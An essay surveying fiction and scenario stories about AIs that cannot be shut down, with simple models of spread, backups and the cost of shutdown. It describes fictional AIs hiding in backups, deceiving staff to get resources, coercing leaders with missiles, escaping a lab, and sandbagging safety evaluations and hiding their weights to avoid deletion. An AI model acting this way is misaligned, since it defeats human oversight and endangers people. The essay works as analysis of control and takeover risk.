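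William Hertling's *A.I. Apocalypse* (2012) has the most detailed account of how the infection becomes intelligent. Leon Tsarev, a schoolboy who wants to study biology, has an uncle who supplies Russian criminals with a botnet, a collection of other people's computers that they control remotely. Improved defences have shrunk the botnet, and the criminals threaten to kill the uncle and then Leon unless somebody restores it. Leon writes a virus called Phage. According to the review on the website Fourmilab, Phage can evolve and can also add useful algorithms from the systems it infects to itself, as bacteria take genes from one another. Hertling avoids the problem of random changes by having Phage borrow working code written by programmers around the world.

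Leon's uncle releases Phage on the 5,000 computers left in his botnet. While Leon sleeps, it takes over most of the world's connected devices, and telephones, vehicles, door locks and utilities stop working. If there are ten billion devices and Leon sleeps for eight hours, the number of infected machines doubles about 21 times, or about once every 23 minutes. Different versions of Phage then begin to cooperate, and combinations do better than single copies, as happened when single cells formed the first animals. The result becomes conscious, and eventually there is a civilisation of such beings, some friendly to people and some not.

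At first, Phage doesn't fit the definition of self-improvement, because no AI is rewriting itself. Versions arise, most disappear, and the average improves. Only after Phage wakes could any part of it set out to become more capable. Firewalls keep it out of high-security military networks and the private network of ELOPe, an older and mostly benign AI that has to use much of its capacity for defence. The reviewer on Mal Warwick on Books sees in Hertling's novels the theme that general AI might evolve by accident from an attempt to do something else.

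The diplomat Joelle Jenny used the same idea, but with unintelligent programs, in "A Tangled Web", a scenario she wrote for the World Economic Forum's 2018 report on global risks and explained in the Forum's *AI weeds*. In her scenario, people give useful programs one ability after another, each for a sensible reason. They let the programs hide from antivirus software, copy themselves, move to where the data is, and modify their own code. Programs with all these abilities begin to evolve, and slowly fill the internet's memory and bandwidth like weeds. They don't plan anything or end the world. Jenny's scenario is more cautious than Hertling's novel, but she doesn't explain why people would keep expanding these permissions after the first few outbreaks, or how the remote off switch she asks for would work on a program that can edit itself.

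### The comparison with a retrovirus

Some of these plots are closer to one particular kind of biological virus. A retrovirus, of which HIV is the best-known example, carries its genes as RNA, whereas human cells store theirs as DNA. It infects a cell in this order:

1. The virus enters the cell and copies its RNA into DNA, using an enzyme called reverse transcriptase.
2. Another enzyme, integrase, inserts this DNA into the cell's own chromosomes.
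3. The inserted genes may produce new viruses at once, or they may do nothing for years.
4. Whenever the cell divides, it copies the virus's genes along with its own.

The third step makes HIV hard to cure. Drugs can stop the virus from infecting new cells, but they don't remove the viral genes that lie dormant in cells already infected, so the virus usually returns within weeks if a patient stops taking the drugs. The fourth step can go on for a very long time. About 8% of human DNA consists of the remains of retroviruses that infected our ancestors' egg or sperm cells.

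Each step has a counterpart in stories about AIs that nobody can remove:

| The retrovirus | The fictional AI |
|---|---|
| turns its genes into DNA and inserts them into the cell's | rewrites the software of its host computer to include itself |
| lies dormant | hides, doing nothing that would give it away |
| multiplies when the cell copies its own DNA | comes back when people restore their backups |
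| stays for as long as the cell lives | stays until people destroy the host |

There is no confirmed example of a story that calls its AI a retrovirus, so the word is a description of the device, not the novelists' own term. The nearest word they use is "phage", short for bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria. Some bacteriophages insert their genes into the host's DNA, as retroviruses do, and then stay dormant. Hertling named his virus after bacteriophages, but it multiplies immediately and openly. In Brunner's novel a phage is a program that wipes whatever it takes in, and one character describes a tapeworm as the exact inverse.

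The row about backups matters most in practice. Suppose an AI enters a company's computers on 1 March and does nothing noticeable until 1 June, while the company makes a backup every night. Every backup since 1 March contains the AI, and restoring any of them brings it back. The company has to restore a copy from February and lose three months of work. If it keeps backups for only 60 days, it has no clean copy left. The company's own precaution has copied the AI, as a dividing cell copies a retrovirus. The backups that worried Haflinger might have failed in this way if his worm had been in them.

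The comparison is weakest in its last row. A technician can restore a computer by erasing it completely and reinstalling its software from the manufacturer's original, but a doctor can't do the same for a patient. The closest medical equivalent is a bone marrow or stem cell transplant, which has cured a handful of people of HIV by replacing most of their immune cells, usually with cells from a donor whose mutation keeps out the common forms of the virus. This is like reinstalling the software and patching it at the same time. A transplant is too dangerous for patients who don't need one for another reason, such as leukaemia, while reinstalling a computer's software is routine.

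An AI is inseparable from its host, then, only if something other than the hardware is irreplaceable. That could be data that exists nowhere else, or a network that people can't do without for as long as the cleaning takes. Brunner's character has the network in mind when he tells his superior that they can't kill the worm "short of demolishing the net", which is possible but would destroy a system the country runs on.

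In Paul Preuss's *Human Error* (1985), a computer infects people biologically. According to Kirkus Reviews (1985), the novel's supercomputer depends on Epicell, a DNA computer that two scientists have developed from a disabled polio virus. Epicell can grow to solve problems that are too hard for it. People who handle it develop what look like colds, and it then grows inside their brains. The first victims die, but later ones survive with perfect memories, instant calculation and stronger feelings. The infection passes from the computer to people rather than through a network. Real polio is also not a retrovirus, so it doesn't copy its genes into DNA or leave anything in the chromosomes of the cells it infects. Because Epicell greatly benefits some of its victims, it is more like a new organ than a disease.

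### When an infection dies out

Whether an infection lasts depends on two rates. Suppose that an AI has 10,000 copies, that each makes 0.2 new copies a day on average, and that people find and remove copies at a rate of 0.5 a day for each one in existence. The population then shrinks at a rate of 0.3 a day, and after *t* days the expected number of copies is

10,000 × e^(−0.3*t*).

The expected number of copies falls to one after ln(10,000) / 0.3 ≈ 31 days, but the actual number could be zero or more than one. If copying and removal happen at random at these rates, the chance that the AI is gone by then is about 55%. To be 99% sure, people would have to keep removing copies for about 44 days in total.

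Starting with a million copies instead of 10,000 makes the infection last only about 15 days longer. But if the two rates are swapped, so that each copy makes 0.5 new ones a day and people remove only 0.2, the number of copies doubles every 2.3 days and passes a billion in less than six weeks. Doubling the removal rate to 0.4 would still be too little to stop the growth, but tripling it to 0.6 would end the infection.

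Novelists who want an unstoppable AI assume that it always spreads faster than people remove it, and they seldom mention the rate of removal. The assumption is defensible for the first few days, when nobody has noticed the AI and almost no copies are being removed. It is harder to defend later, when every programmer in the world is working on a cure and uninfected computers are becoming scarce.

Even a fast-growing infection can fail at the start. If each copy makes an average of 0.5 new copies a day and people remove copies at a rate of 0.2 a day each, a single escaped copy has a 40% chance of dying out along with all its descendants, because people may remove it before it has spread. For ten separate copies, the chance that all of them die out is only about one in 10,000. Leon's uncle starts with 5,000 computers, so his risk of failing this way is negligible.

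People also don't have to protect every computer to stop the AI. If the copies try computers at random, patching 60% of them against the infection reduces the 0.5 new copies a day to 0.2, just enough to replace the copies that are removed. If more than 60% are patched, the AI starts to die out. Vaccination can end an epidemic in the same way while some people are still unprotected.

Dormant copies change the result, though less than the stories suggest. Suppose that people are winning, with the original rates of 0.2 and 0.5, but that old backups release one copy a day. The number of active copies then settles at about 1 / 0.3, or a little over three, each lasting two days on average. With so few copies, the AI is not ruling the world, but it never quite disappears. People can never stop looking for it, as HIV patients can't stop taking their drugs.

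An AI that keeps finding new flaws would reverse this. Each new flaw makes some of the patched computers vulnerable again, so the protected share falls and the AI copies itself faster. Lerner's and Hertling's infections win because they evolve faster than programmers can respond. If they lost that lead, the protected share would rise and the infections would start to die out.

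## An AI that supplies and defends itself, and that people need

An AI that spreads across the world's computers still needs people to power, cool and repair them. If people were desperate enough to give up those computers, they could shut the AI down. Novelists prevent this in two ways. In some stories, the AI handles its own power, repairs and defence, so people can't stop it by abandoning the computers. In others, people could still switch it off but don't, because they depend on it or because it has threatened to punish them. The two devices often appear together, since an AI that runs the power stations controls everyone's electricity as well as its own.

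### "The Machine Stops"

The oldest machine of this kind appears in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909). People live alone in small underground rooms, and the Machine supplies their food, air, light, music and conversation. Its Mending Apparatus repairs the rest of it, and the Machine runs for generations before it breaks down. People worship it, but Forster never shows it thinking, so it is a precursor to the unstoppable AI rather than an example of one.

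The Mending Apparatus also protects the Machine. A young man called Kuno climbs a forgotten ventilation shaft to the surface. The apparatus mends the hole he made in the tunnel, and then long white worms come up the shaft after him. They bind his feet and drag him underground, along with all the ferns and brushwood they can move, and one of them kills a woman who has come to help him. The worms don't need to hate Kuno to do this, because clearing him away is part of the repair.

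Some time later the authorities abolish respirators, the masks that people from underground need on the surface. Few people object, because hardly anyone goes there. By now nobody understands the whole Machine. Its designers left full instructions when they died, but each of their successors has mastered only part of them.

The first faults are small ones, such as sighing noises in the music, mouldy artificial fruit and bath water that stinks. People complain to a committee, which promises to forward their complaints, and then they get used to the faults. They become angry only when beds fail to appear all over the world, and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending. This admission calms everyone down. The air and light get worse, and then the communication system stops without warning. Kuno and his mother die with the rest of their city, but outcasts on the surface survive.

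Forster had found a real problem with machines that repair themselves, since something has to repair the repair system. Suppose a repair system has a 1% chance of breaking down each year and nothing can fix it. The chance that it still works after 69 years is 0.99^69, or about half. But if the Machine had two such systems, each able to mend the other within a week, repair would fail only when both were broken at once, which would happen on average about once in 260,000 years.

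A second Mending Apparatus would therefore have saved the Machine from ordinary breakdowns, but not from a fault in something both apparatuses needed. The obvious candidate in Forster's story is the power station in France that supplies the whole world. It gives the Machine a core, and one of the emergency measures is to ask the people of Sumatra to study how the station works.

### *Computer One* and the off switch

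The machine in Warwick Collins's *Computer One* (1993) makes its own replacements. Collins wrote the novel in 1991, which he later said was before anybody had heard of the internet (Taylor, 1998, *The ghost in the machine*). Computer One is an international network that controls production, transport and commerce. It also maintains itself, and people's main problem is how to fill their free time. Enzo Yakuda, a professor who studies ants, bees and wasps, notices that radioactivity in the air is increasing and concludes that Computer One has become a species in its own right and is getting rid of its chief competitor, humanity.

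Yakuda explains this to a conference on leisure, which receives it coldly. When he and a colleague visit a disused power station, they find evidence of a radiation leak that somebody or something has covered up. The mirrors of a solar power station then turn towards the two men and burn the colleague to death. Computer One goes on to destroy people, animals and plants, mostly offstage, until Yakuda and a community living apart from the network disable it with a computer virus. Taylor called the novel immensely sharp and subtle, but Publishers Weekly's *Computer One* (1997), a review of the American edition, found that it added little to the premise of Brown's "Answer".

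Prospect's *Lock up your laptops*, an essay apparently by Collins himself, gives the reasoning behind the plot. It is meant to explain how a network could turn on people without consciousness or malice:

1. Engineers instruct a computer system to repair itself.
2. The system mends parts that have failed, and also looks for parts that might fail.
3. It searches its surroundings for anything else that could cause a malfunction.
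4. People are in those surroundings, and they can interfere with the system.
5. The system therefore acts as though it were defending itself against them.

The fourth step is the weak one because it assumes that the system treats interference by its owners as a malfunction. Its makers decide what counts as a fault. If they define a machine that has stopped on their orders as working properly, the system has no reason to guard against them. They might define a fault badly, and Forster's worms show how easily that could happen. But even a system that regarded people as a danger would lose its mechanics by killing them, so Collins's argument also requires the network to make its own parts. The essay predicted that within 40 years computers would run the factories that make computers and control the energy supply, in what it called a "closed loop".

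Collins had made a similar case in *The Spectator* in October 1994, and Cahn (1994), a reader in Cambridge, wrote to the magazine with three objections. Cahn argued first that people have fingers, so they can switch computers off or break the connections between them. Second, computers can design circuits but can't make their own parts, because they can't cut metal or mould plastic. The third objection was that switching a computer off is like giving it an anaesthetic, because people can always switch it back on.

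The second objection describes only the factories of 1994, but it does show how demanding a closed loop is. A network that makes 999 of the 1,000 things it needs will still run down when its stock of the last one is gone. As for the fingers, the Prospect essay answers that somebody must design and install a switch before anyone can use it, and invites readers who disagree to "switch off" the internet. This goes too far, because the internet has millions of plugs and circuit breakers, even though it has no single switch. The essay is more convincing when it asks which authority people would trust with one.

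The essay's real-life example is the stock-market crash of 1987, when computers sold shares into a falling market. According to the essay, a human decision to close the markets limited the damage. In fact the New York Stock Exchange stayed open and had no automatic trading halts until 1988, so the example supports the essay's point better than its author realised.

Cahn's comparison with an anaesthetic is true of the computer but not of everyone who relies on it. If the computer runs a hospital's ventilators, turning it off for an hour will kill patients, even though the computer itself can be restarted.

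### *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*

In James P. Hogan's 1979 novel *The Two Faces Of Tomorrow*, a worldwide computer network runs a civilisation that has become too complicated for anyone else to manage, but the network has no common sense. When surveyors ask it to clear a ridge on the Moon, it bombards the ridge and almost kills them. Engineers could fix this with a new AI that has judgement and can reprogram itself. They hold back, according to the novel's Goodreads page, because they don't know whether they could turn it off if it tried to take over, so they try to find out by experiment.

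Raymond Dyer and his team think the experiment is too dangerous for Earth, so they install the AI, Spartacus, on a space station called Janus. Spartacus runs the station and can repair itself. According to FictionDB's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, they also program it with a survival instinct to make the test severe. In LibraryThing's summary of *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, they plan to goad Spartacus into attacking the crew, study how it learns to protect itself, and then turn it off. If that fails, they can destroy the station. Spartacus learns faster than they expected, and the experiment becomes a battle for control of Janus.

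The plan is sensible in one respect, because it gives a distributed AI a single location again. Losing Janus would be terrible for the people aboard, but nobody on Earth depends on it. Baen's page for the reissue *Cyber Rogues* mentions the plan's obvious gap, which is that Spartacus might carry the fight to Earth first.

The experiment also makes Spartacus harder to shut down, because it can learn from each attack. Dark Horse's page for a comic-book version of *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* describes the attacks as a series of escalating tests. If Dyer's team has five ways to cut off Spartacus's power and starts with the mildest, Spartacus will have learned from four attacks before the team tries the strongest. Trying the strongest method first would be a better test of whether the switch works, but would show much less about how the AI adapts.

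The test also cannot show whether an AI would want to survive. SFBook's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1999) describes the novel's premise as a series of steps in which intelligence probably brings self-awareness, self-awareness probably brings a survival instinct, and the instinct could lead the AI to remove threats such as "humans and their busy fingers". Dyer's team builds in the instinct, so the experiment skips the first two steps, which are the most doubtful. It can show how hard an AI with this instinct is to stop, which is worth knowing before anyone connects one to the world's computers.

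### ELOPe's helpers

In William Hertling's *Avogadro Corp* (2011), the AI gets people to supply and defend it, so it doesn't need automatic factories. ELOPe begins as a tool that rewords emails so that their readers are more likely to agree. Its designer, David Ryan, fears that his company will cancel the project, so he adds a hidden instruction that makes ELOPe promote its own success. ELOPe then starts sending persuasive emails on its own, and uses them to get more servers and programmers, and eventually armed defences for the company's floating data centres. The people who help it think they are answering reasonable requests from colleagues.

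ELOPe shows that an AI can escape human control long before it can do without human labour. Its deception looks fragile, since a company that confirmed large orders by telephone might have caught it early. But once contractors have installed the weapons, ELOPe no longer needs to keep them deceived.

By the time of the sequel, *A.I. Apocalypse*, ELOPe is protected by its status as a lawful business and by a political ally. Fourmilab describes it as a separate company, run by one of its creators, that operates its own data centres. Avogadro's chief executive has become president of the United States, and the reviewer has no doubt that ELOPe helped. The public still doesn't know that ELOPe exists.

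### The price of using the switch

ELOPe is largely benign by then, so its few confidants have another reason to leave it running, which is that they would lose something by turning it off. A simple rule describes their choice. Let *p* be the probability that an AI will cause a disaster if it keeps running, *L* the harm the disaster would do, and *C* the harm of shutting the AI down. People should shut it down if

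*p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose that *L* is 100. If shutdown would do 5 units of harm, a 5% risk of disaster is enough to justify it. If people come to rely on the AI until shutdown would do 40 units of harm, the risk has to exceed 40%. Evidence that once justified shutdown is now far too weak, even though the AI may be no safer.

A plot can therefore keep people from shutting the AI down by making it look safe, which lowers their estimate of *p*, or by making shutdown more harmful, which raises *C*. ELOPe does the first by behaving well and staying hidden. Computer One does both, because the cover-up of the radiation leak conceals the danger while the network runs everything people use. In Forster's story, the end of the respirators raises *C* because people can no longer go outside if the Machine stops. Hogan's scientists instead lower the harm of destroying the AI by moving it to Janus, and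 they provoke it because they hope to get a better estimate of *p*.

People can come to depend on an AI without any plotting on its part. In a scenario from a New Statesman article, people hand over banks first and then decisions that involve ethics and taste, because the computers make fewer mistakes and refusing would seem perverse. If people then threaten to unplug the computer, it can make a threat of its own. Each transfer looks like an improvement by itself, and the people who approve it don't have to consider how much more disruptive it will make switching the computer off.

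*C* should be lower if a shutdown can be reversed. If people can restart the AI after a day, they can turn it off briefly to see what happens, and the only loss is from the interruption, although real internet shutdowns can be expensive too. The leaders in D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966) try something close to this.

### *Colossus*

In Jones's novel and the 1970 film, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, people build the AI's defences. Charles Forbin designs Colossus to control the American nuclear arsenal from a sealed site inside the Rocky Mountains. In the film, it has its own nuclear reactor and is surrounded by a barrier of radiation. The President proudly announces that no one can interfere with it. The defences are meant to ensure that no enemy can stop Colossus from retaliating, but they also keep out its designers, because Forbin has left himself no way in.

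Colossus first surprises people by reporting that there is another system. The Soviet Union has built a similar machine, Guardian. The two computers ask for a link, and both governments agree. The computers start with elementary mathematics but soon use a language of their own to exchange ideas that nobody can follow. The leaders fear for their military secrets and cut the link.

As far as the leaders know, cutting the link is a precaution that does almost no harm, since both machines keep running and the link can be restored at any time. The computers demand the connection back, and when the leaders refuse, each computer fires a nuclear missile at the other's country within minutes. In the novel, the leaders give in and the computers destroy both missiles in flight, but the explosions still kill thousands. In the film, Colossus stops the missile heading for Texas, but the other missile destroys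 a Soviet oil field and a nearby town.

The leaders can defend their decision under the rule, and they can defend every later surrender the same way. Colossus orders the death of Guardian's creator and has Forbin watched day and night. It later claims authority over the world. At each stage, conceding does less harm than another missile would, so obeying looks right until the leaders have nothing left to concede. If the reprisal would be as bad as the disaster, *C* equals *L* and *p* would have to exceed 100%, so even certainty that Colossus will cause the disaster would not justify trying to stop it.

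Forbin sees that the missiles Colossus uses as a threat are also its weakness. A reactor supplies its electricity, but it still depends on people to service the missiles. He persuades Colossus that he and a colleague, Cleo Markham, are lovers who need privacy in bed, and she carries messages to the others. They plan to disable the warheads during routine maintenance. In the film, they expect the work to take three years, but then Colossus orders the missiles re-aimed at countries it doesn't yet control, which gives the engineers a chance to work faster.

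The plan is hard for the same reason as hunting down every copy of a replicated AI, since it fails if Colossus notices just one of many acts of sabotage. Disabling only half the missiles would achieve little, because the other half would be as effective a threat as the full arsenal.

When Colossus notices the sabotage in the novel, it detonates a tampered warhead in its silo and then fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles. In the film it explodes two missiles in their silos as a lesson. The film also includes a second sabotage attempt, in which programmers try to overload Colossus with a doctored test program, and Colossus has them executed. In both versions it then orders an even more powerful computer to be built, on the Isle of Wight in the book and on Crete in the film, and tells Forbin that people will come to love Colossus.

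*Colossus* has the most convincing reason of these stories for leaving an AI switched on, because the AI's threat to fire missiles doesn't depend on any unexplained power. Its designers wanted a machine that would fire without hesitation and that nobody could stop from firing. Jones is less convincing about the long run. A commercial reactor needs new fuel every year or two, and a submarine's can last for decades, but Colossus would eventually need people to refuel it. It needs working missiles to force them to do that, and it needs power to force them to maintain the missiles. Either failure could lead to the other, so Colossus has good reason to want its new computer quickly.

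### *Daemon*

The threat in Daniel Suarez's *Daemon* (2006) is the loss of a company's data, which most readers would find more familiar than nuclear missiles. When Matthew Sobol, a computer game designer, dies of brain cancer, the publication of his obituary activates the Daemon, a program he has hidden on many machines. It kills two programmers who unknowingly helped write it. Then it infiltrates hundreds of companies and uses their money and computers to recruit people and build driverless cars that can kill. Companies that try to remove the Daemon risk destruction, so most put up with it.

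The Daemon is distributed and very hard to shut down, but it is not a self-improving mind. Sobol wrote its responses before he died, much as he would have scripted enemies in a game, and the program carries them out when the events he foresaw occur. Its human recruits supply most of the intelligence it lacks.

This makes its threats more credible. People argue with Colossus, which could change its mind or be bluffing, but nobody can argue with Sobol. A program that automatically wrecks any company that deletes it will do so even when this no longer serves a purpose. But a fixed set of responses should have gaps, and investigators who worked out the triggers could avoid setting them off. Suarez deals with this by having Sobol anticipate most of what they would try.

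To protect the infected companies that the Daemon holds hostage, the government falsely blames the whole affair on Peter Sebeck, the detective who first investigated it, and rushes him to execution. The Daemon secretly keeps him from dying. Natalie Philips, a government cryptographer, objects to sacrificing an innocent man for the companies' sake.

The shutdown rule also treats everybody as one decision-maker, but each company decides separately. Suppose 500 companies are infected and share any harm equally. The eventual disaster would do 100 units of harm, and removing the Daemon everywhere would do 40. If *p* is 50%, the expected harm of leaving it alone is 50, so the companies should all remove it together. But a company that acts alone suffers 0.08 units of harm for certain and leaves the Daemon running in 499 others, so its share of the expected disaster, 0.1 units, hardly changes. Each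 company does better to wait for the rest, and they all keep the Daemon.

Only an agreement to act together would get round this, and the Daemon can punish the first companies that try to arrange one.

### Where the rule fails

Coordinated action still might not work, and the rule takes for granted that a shutdown succeeds. Yakuda's fear in *Computer One*, as Wonder Book's *Computer One* describes it, is that by raising the alarm he will bring about the extermination he is warning of. Let *s* be the chance that an attempted shutdown works, and suppose that a failed attempt does the same harm *C* and also makes the disaster certain. People should then try only if

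*p* > *C*/*L* + (1 − *s*).

With *L* at 100, *C* at 5 and a 70% chance of success, the risk has to exceed 35% instead of 5%. A defence that works 30% of the time therefore deters people almost as well as their dependence on the AI does. But by the same calculation, they also have a reason to prepare in secret until *s* is high, as Forbin tries to do.

The rule gives no usable answer if *L* is enormous. If human extinction counts as a million units of harm, and shutdown as 40, a risk above 0.004% would justify switching the AI off. Nobody can estimate the danger from a new kind of machine that precisely. People who acted on this figure would have to shut down almost anything that might conceivably kill everyone, and would never learn which machines had been safe.

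A mistake about time is probably more common in these stories. The rule compares shutting the AI down now with never shutting it down, but people could also do it next year. Suppose that *C* starts at 5 and grows by 5 a year as people hand more work to the AI, and that the risk climbs steadily from 4% to 35% over seven years. In the seventh year, *C* is 40 and the expected harm is 35. People following the rule would have waited every year, although anyone who had foreseen the increase would have shut the AI down at the start, when *C* was 5.

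Forster's people make a worse version of this mistake, because the Machine will stop no matter what they decide. They can only choose when and how they suffer the harm of losing it. If they had stopped it in stages while they still had respirators, some of them could have walked out to join the people on the surface. By the time the lights fail, they have no respirators, and the way out is through a dark tunnel full of people.

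## Speed and secrecy before anyone can act

The people in Forster's story had years to leave the Machine and wasted them. In other writers' stories, people don't have that chance, because the AI either improves faster than they can decide what to do or hides until a decision no longer matters.

Both devices affect the same race. Suppose that nobody can shut an AI down once it has been dangerous for *T* days. People need *N* days to notice the danger and another *R* days to agree on a response and carry it out. They are in time only if

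*N* + *R* < *T*.

If *T* is 30 days, *N* is 10 and *R* is 15, people finish with five days to spare. An AI that improves twice as fast might cut *T* to 15, which would make them ten days late. An AI that improves at the original speed can still win by hiding for six more days, or by discrediting the people who discover it so that the argument about what to do takes three weeks instead of two.

### Skynet's twenty-five days

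In James Cameron's *Terminator 2* (1991), the Terminator, a robot from the future, tells John Connor's mother, Sarah, how Skynet starts a nuclear war. An Associated Press article that WTOP carried in July 2026 quotes his account. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, and the military removes human decisions from strategic defence. Skynet then "begins to learn at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. When people panic and try to shut it down, it fires missiles at Russia to provoke a counterattack on the United States, and three billion people die.

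Learning at a geometric rate means multiplying by the same factor in every equal period, but the Terminator doesn't give the factor. At 1% a day, Skynet would be only 28% more capable after 25 days, and at 10% a day about 11 times as capable. Audiences probably imagine something more like one doubling a day, which gives

2^25 = 33,554,432,

or about 34 million times.

Anyone watching this happen would see little until near the end. A week before becoming self-aware, Skynet would have less than 1% of the capability it would have at that moment. A committee that met that day and took a week to decide would be deciding about an AI 128 times as capable as the one it had discussed. This growth would eventually have to stop, since another 25 days would multiply Skynet's capability by 34 million again, and a program can't use more memory than its computers have. *The Terminator* doesn't explain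 where Skynet gets enough memory, though the virus in *Terminator 3* would provide some.

The operators lose, however, because Skynet has controlled the missiles since 4 August, not because it grows quickly. They notice the danger almost at once and immediately try to shut Skynet down, so *N* and *R* are both close to zero. But Skynet could have fired the missiles on 29 August even if it had stopped learning the moment it woke up. Shutdown was safe before it woke up, but nobody had a reason to attempt it. As in *Colossus*, people made the fatal decision before the AI wanted anything, when they chose to build a weapon they couldn't interrupt.

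In the first Terminator film, a soldier from the future says that Skynet decided humanity's fate in a microsecond. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a distributed AI that decided that fast could have used only the machines in one building or a few neighbouring ones. The speed would also have gained it very little, because its missiles would take about half an hour to reach Russia. An AI that thinks a million times faster than people still has to wait for missiles, factories and deliveries, and writers who want a fast takeover need some way round these delays.

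### The witness in *neXt*

In Manny Coto's television series *neXt* (2020), people lose time because they don't believe Paul LeBlanc's warnings about AI. LeBlanc has lost control of his computer company to his brother, and he has a disease that can make him hallucinate. According to Sci-Fi Bulletin's review, at least one person has taken his warnings seriously and tries desperately to reach him. This leads LeBlanc to Shea Salazar, an FBI agent, and they set out with her team to stop neXt, an AI that intends to control the world.

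LeBlanc is right, but he makes a poor witness. Suppose officials start out thinking there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a rogue AI is behind a series of strange events. An ordinary expert might be 100 times as likely to raise the alarm if this were true as if it were false, so that expert's warning should raise their estimate to about 9%. If LeBlanc's illness and his grudge against the company make him only three times as likely to raise it if it were true, his warning should raise their estimate to about 0.3%. If a shutdown is justified above a 5% risk, the officials would be right to act on the expert's warning but not on LeBlanc's, and they would fail to stop the AI despite reasoning correctly.

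NeXt makes this worse by attacking its pursuers individually. Sci-Fi Bulletin says the AI has all the information it needs about them, and people from the agents' pasts turn up unexpectedly. Such an attack looks like a private misfortune to everyone except the victim. It is also a risk for the AI, because each attack convinces the investigators that somebody is working against them. If almost nobody believes LeBlanc, neXt might do better to leave him alone.

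### The scenario story

Since Good's time, AI researchers and forecasters have written scenario stories that show step by step how people might lose control of an AI and how long they would have to prevent it. These stories use the same devices as the novels, but the writers usually say what the story is for and expect readers to dispute the steps.

The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a story about the Omegas, a group inside a large company who secretly build an AI called Prometheus. Prometheus is good at designing AI, and it redesigns itself several times within a day. The Omegas keep it off the internet in case it escapes, and release only what it produces. It earns money from online piecework and then from films. Later it produces inventions and brings the Omegas political influence, until they effectively run the world.

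The Omegas keep Prometheus contained throughout the tale and could switch it off whenever they liked. Nobody else can, because nobody else knows it exists. This secrecy protects the AI's owners from the public, whereas in neXt it is the AI that secrecy protects, and from everyone. Tegmark uses the tale to start a discussion of what future his readers would want, and later in the book he considers how Prometheus might have escaped.

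### One week in Branwen's story

In Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), the AI escapes on the first day. Branwen, a writer who follows machine-learning research closely, wrote the story to help readers imagine a "hard takeoff", a jump from ordinary to overwhelming capability within days or weeks. The takeoff he describes relies only on effects researchers already knew about. He also hopes the story will make the AI of 2022 look unfamiliar. The section headings show the pace, running from "1 Second" through "1 Hour", "1 Day" and "1 Week" to "1 Century".

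A researcher at the fictional company MoogleBook starts a routine experiment because a reviewer has asked for better statistics, then goes out to the bars. The model, HQU, is too small to fall under an international rule requiring a month's notice and an ethics board's approval. At three in the morning it suddenly becomes much better at a whole class of tasks and begins to understand its own situation. Nobody is watching the logs, and the graphs show only a small bump. HQU has read online stories about Clippy, an AI that betrays people to make paperclips, and starts to suspect that it is Clippy. While the researcher sleeps, it copies itself to a rented computer outside the company.

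At this point the one escaped copy is running very slowly, and switching off one machine would destroy it. Clippy, as the story now calls it, doesn't know whether anyone has noticed. Hiding for years would be safer if nobody has, but fatal if somebody has. Clippy is confident but not certain that it is undetected, and because the possible reward is enormous, it decides to move fast. Branwen calls this the biggest mistake it ever makes, though perhaps an unavoidable one.

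The rush looks avoidable. Suppose that hiding succeeds 99% of the time if nobody has noticed and never if somebody has, and that moving fast succeeds 90% of the time in either case. Clippy should then move fast only if it puts the chance that somebody has noticed above 9%. The size of the reward makes no difference because it is the same for both strategies. A tiny doubt could justify the rush only if hiding had hardly any advantage, or if Clippy valued an immediate reward far more than a later one.

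Over the next three days Clippy steals money, rents all the computing power it can find and infects about a billion devices. Small devices run small, specialised versions of Clippy, and larger versions coordinate them. Clippy becomes practically impossible to remove. It is partly replicated and partly split, and Branwen is unusually clear about which parts are which.

The story also explains the AI's speed. Branwen assumes that every tenfold increase in computing power adds about 200 points to the AI's rating, on the scale used to rank chess players. A 200-point gain raises its chance of beating a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 75%. A hundredfold increase in computing power would raise that chance to 91%, and a ten-thousandfold increase to 99%. Diminishing returns like these could stall Good's explosion, but Clippy overcomes them by seizing more than 10,000 times the computing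 power it had. It wins the race mainly by infecting computers to obtain hardware, and its software improves afterwards.

People get a second chance to stop Clippy on the Monday. A government laboratory has built a far larger AI, LevAIthan, out of many small parts that must communicate in forms people can read, with people checking some of the work, which makes it safe but slow. It detects the anomalies in markets and social media, and late in the day its summary for the laboratory's managers includes the instruction to "push the big red button now". The managers lack the authority to do that but can check for a false alarm, so they rerun the analysis, and Clippy has the laboratory destroyed before they finish.

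The managers' rule is sensible for slow emergencies. If only one alarm in 100 is real, a laboratory that acted on every alarm would order 99 unnecessary shutdowns for each useful one. But the rule sets no time limit on checking, and a day's delay does much more harm when the AI doubles its resources every few hours. By Wednesday a few people understand what has happened. On Thursday they begin to close down the internet, but this mostly stops the companies that obey the order, not the AI. Within a month the AI has killed everyone.

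### AIs that can wait

In Growiec's *The Best of All Possible Worlds* (2025), the AI takes more than six years. Growiec says that many people dismiss human extinction by AI as science fiction, and that he wants to illustrate how even a seemingly friendly AI could cause it within a few years or a little over a decade. In his afterword, he also asks readers to join protests against building AI that matches people in general ability.

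A fictional version of OpenAI trains his AI, OnionAI, on isolated servers and tests it for dangerous abilities. OnionAI knows that a "critical" rating would probably lead to its deletion, so it deliberately gives some wrong answers and leaves instructions for its later versions to do the same until training is over. The company rates it a medium risk in every category.

A test like this can't distinguish an AI that is incapable from one that is pretending, since both give the same answers. But the engineers have some reason to suspect pretending, because OnionAI beats every other benchmark and is oddly clumsy on the safety tests. Two of them wonder aloud whether it knew that it was still in training. Management hears the same worry at a meeting on a Wednesday, promises to think about it, and decides on the Friday to release the AI. The engineers suspect that the managers thought mainly about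 the cost of training, the shareholders and the government, which has declared AI a national priority. The two days between the meeting and the decision are the last time the AI could easily have been shut down. Earlier in the story, one of the engineers points out that the company has no kill switch, and a colleague suggests that he email management and schedule a meeting.

After its release, OnionAI stores copies of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, in 1,442 places in 112 countries. It leaves most of the copies dormant and goes on politely answering questions. Later it announces that it has taken over, and it ends wars and arrests criminals. Most people get used to it because it behaves so well.

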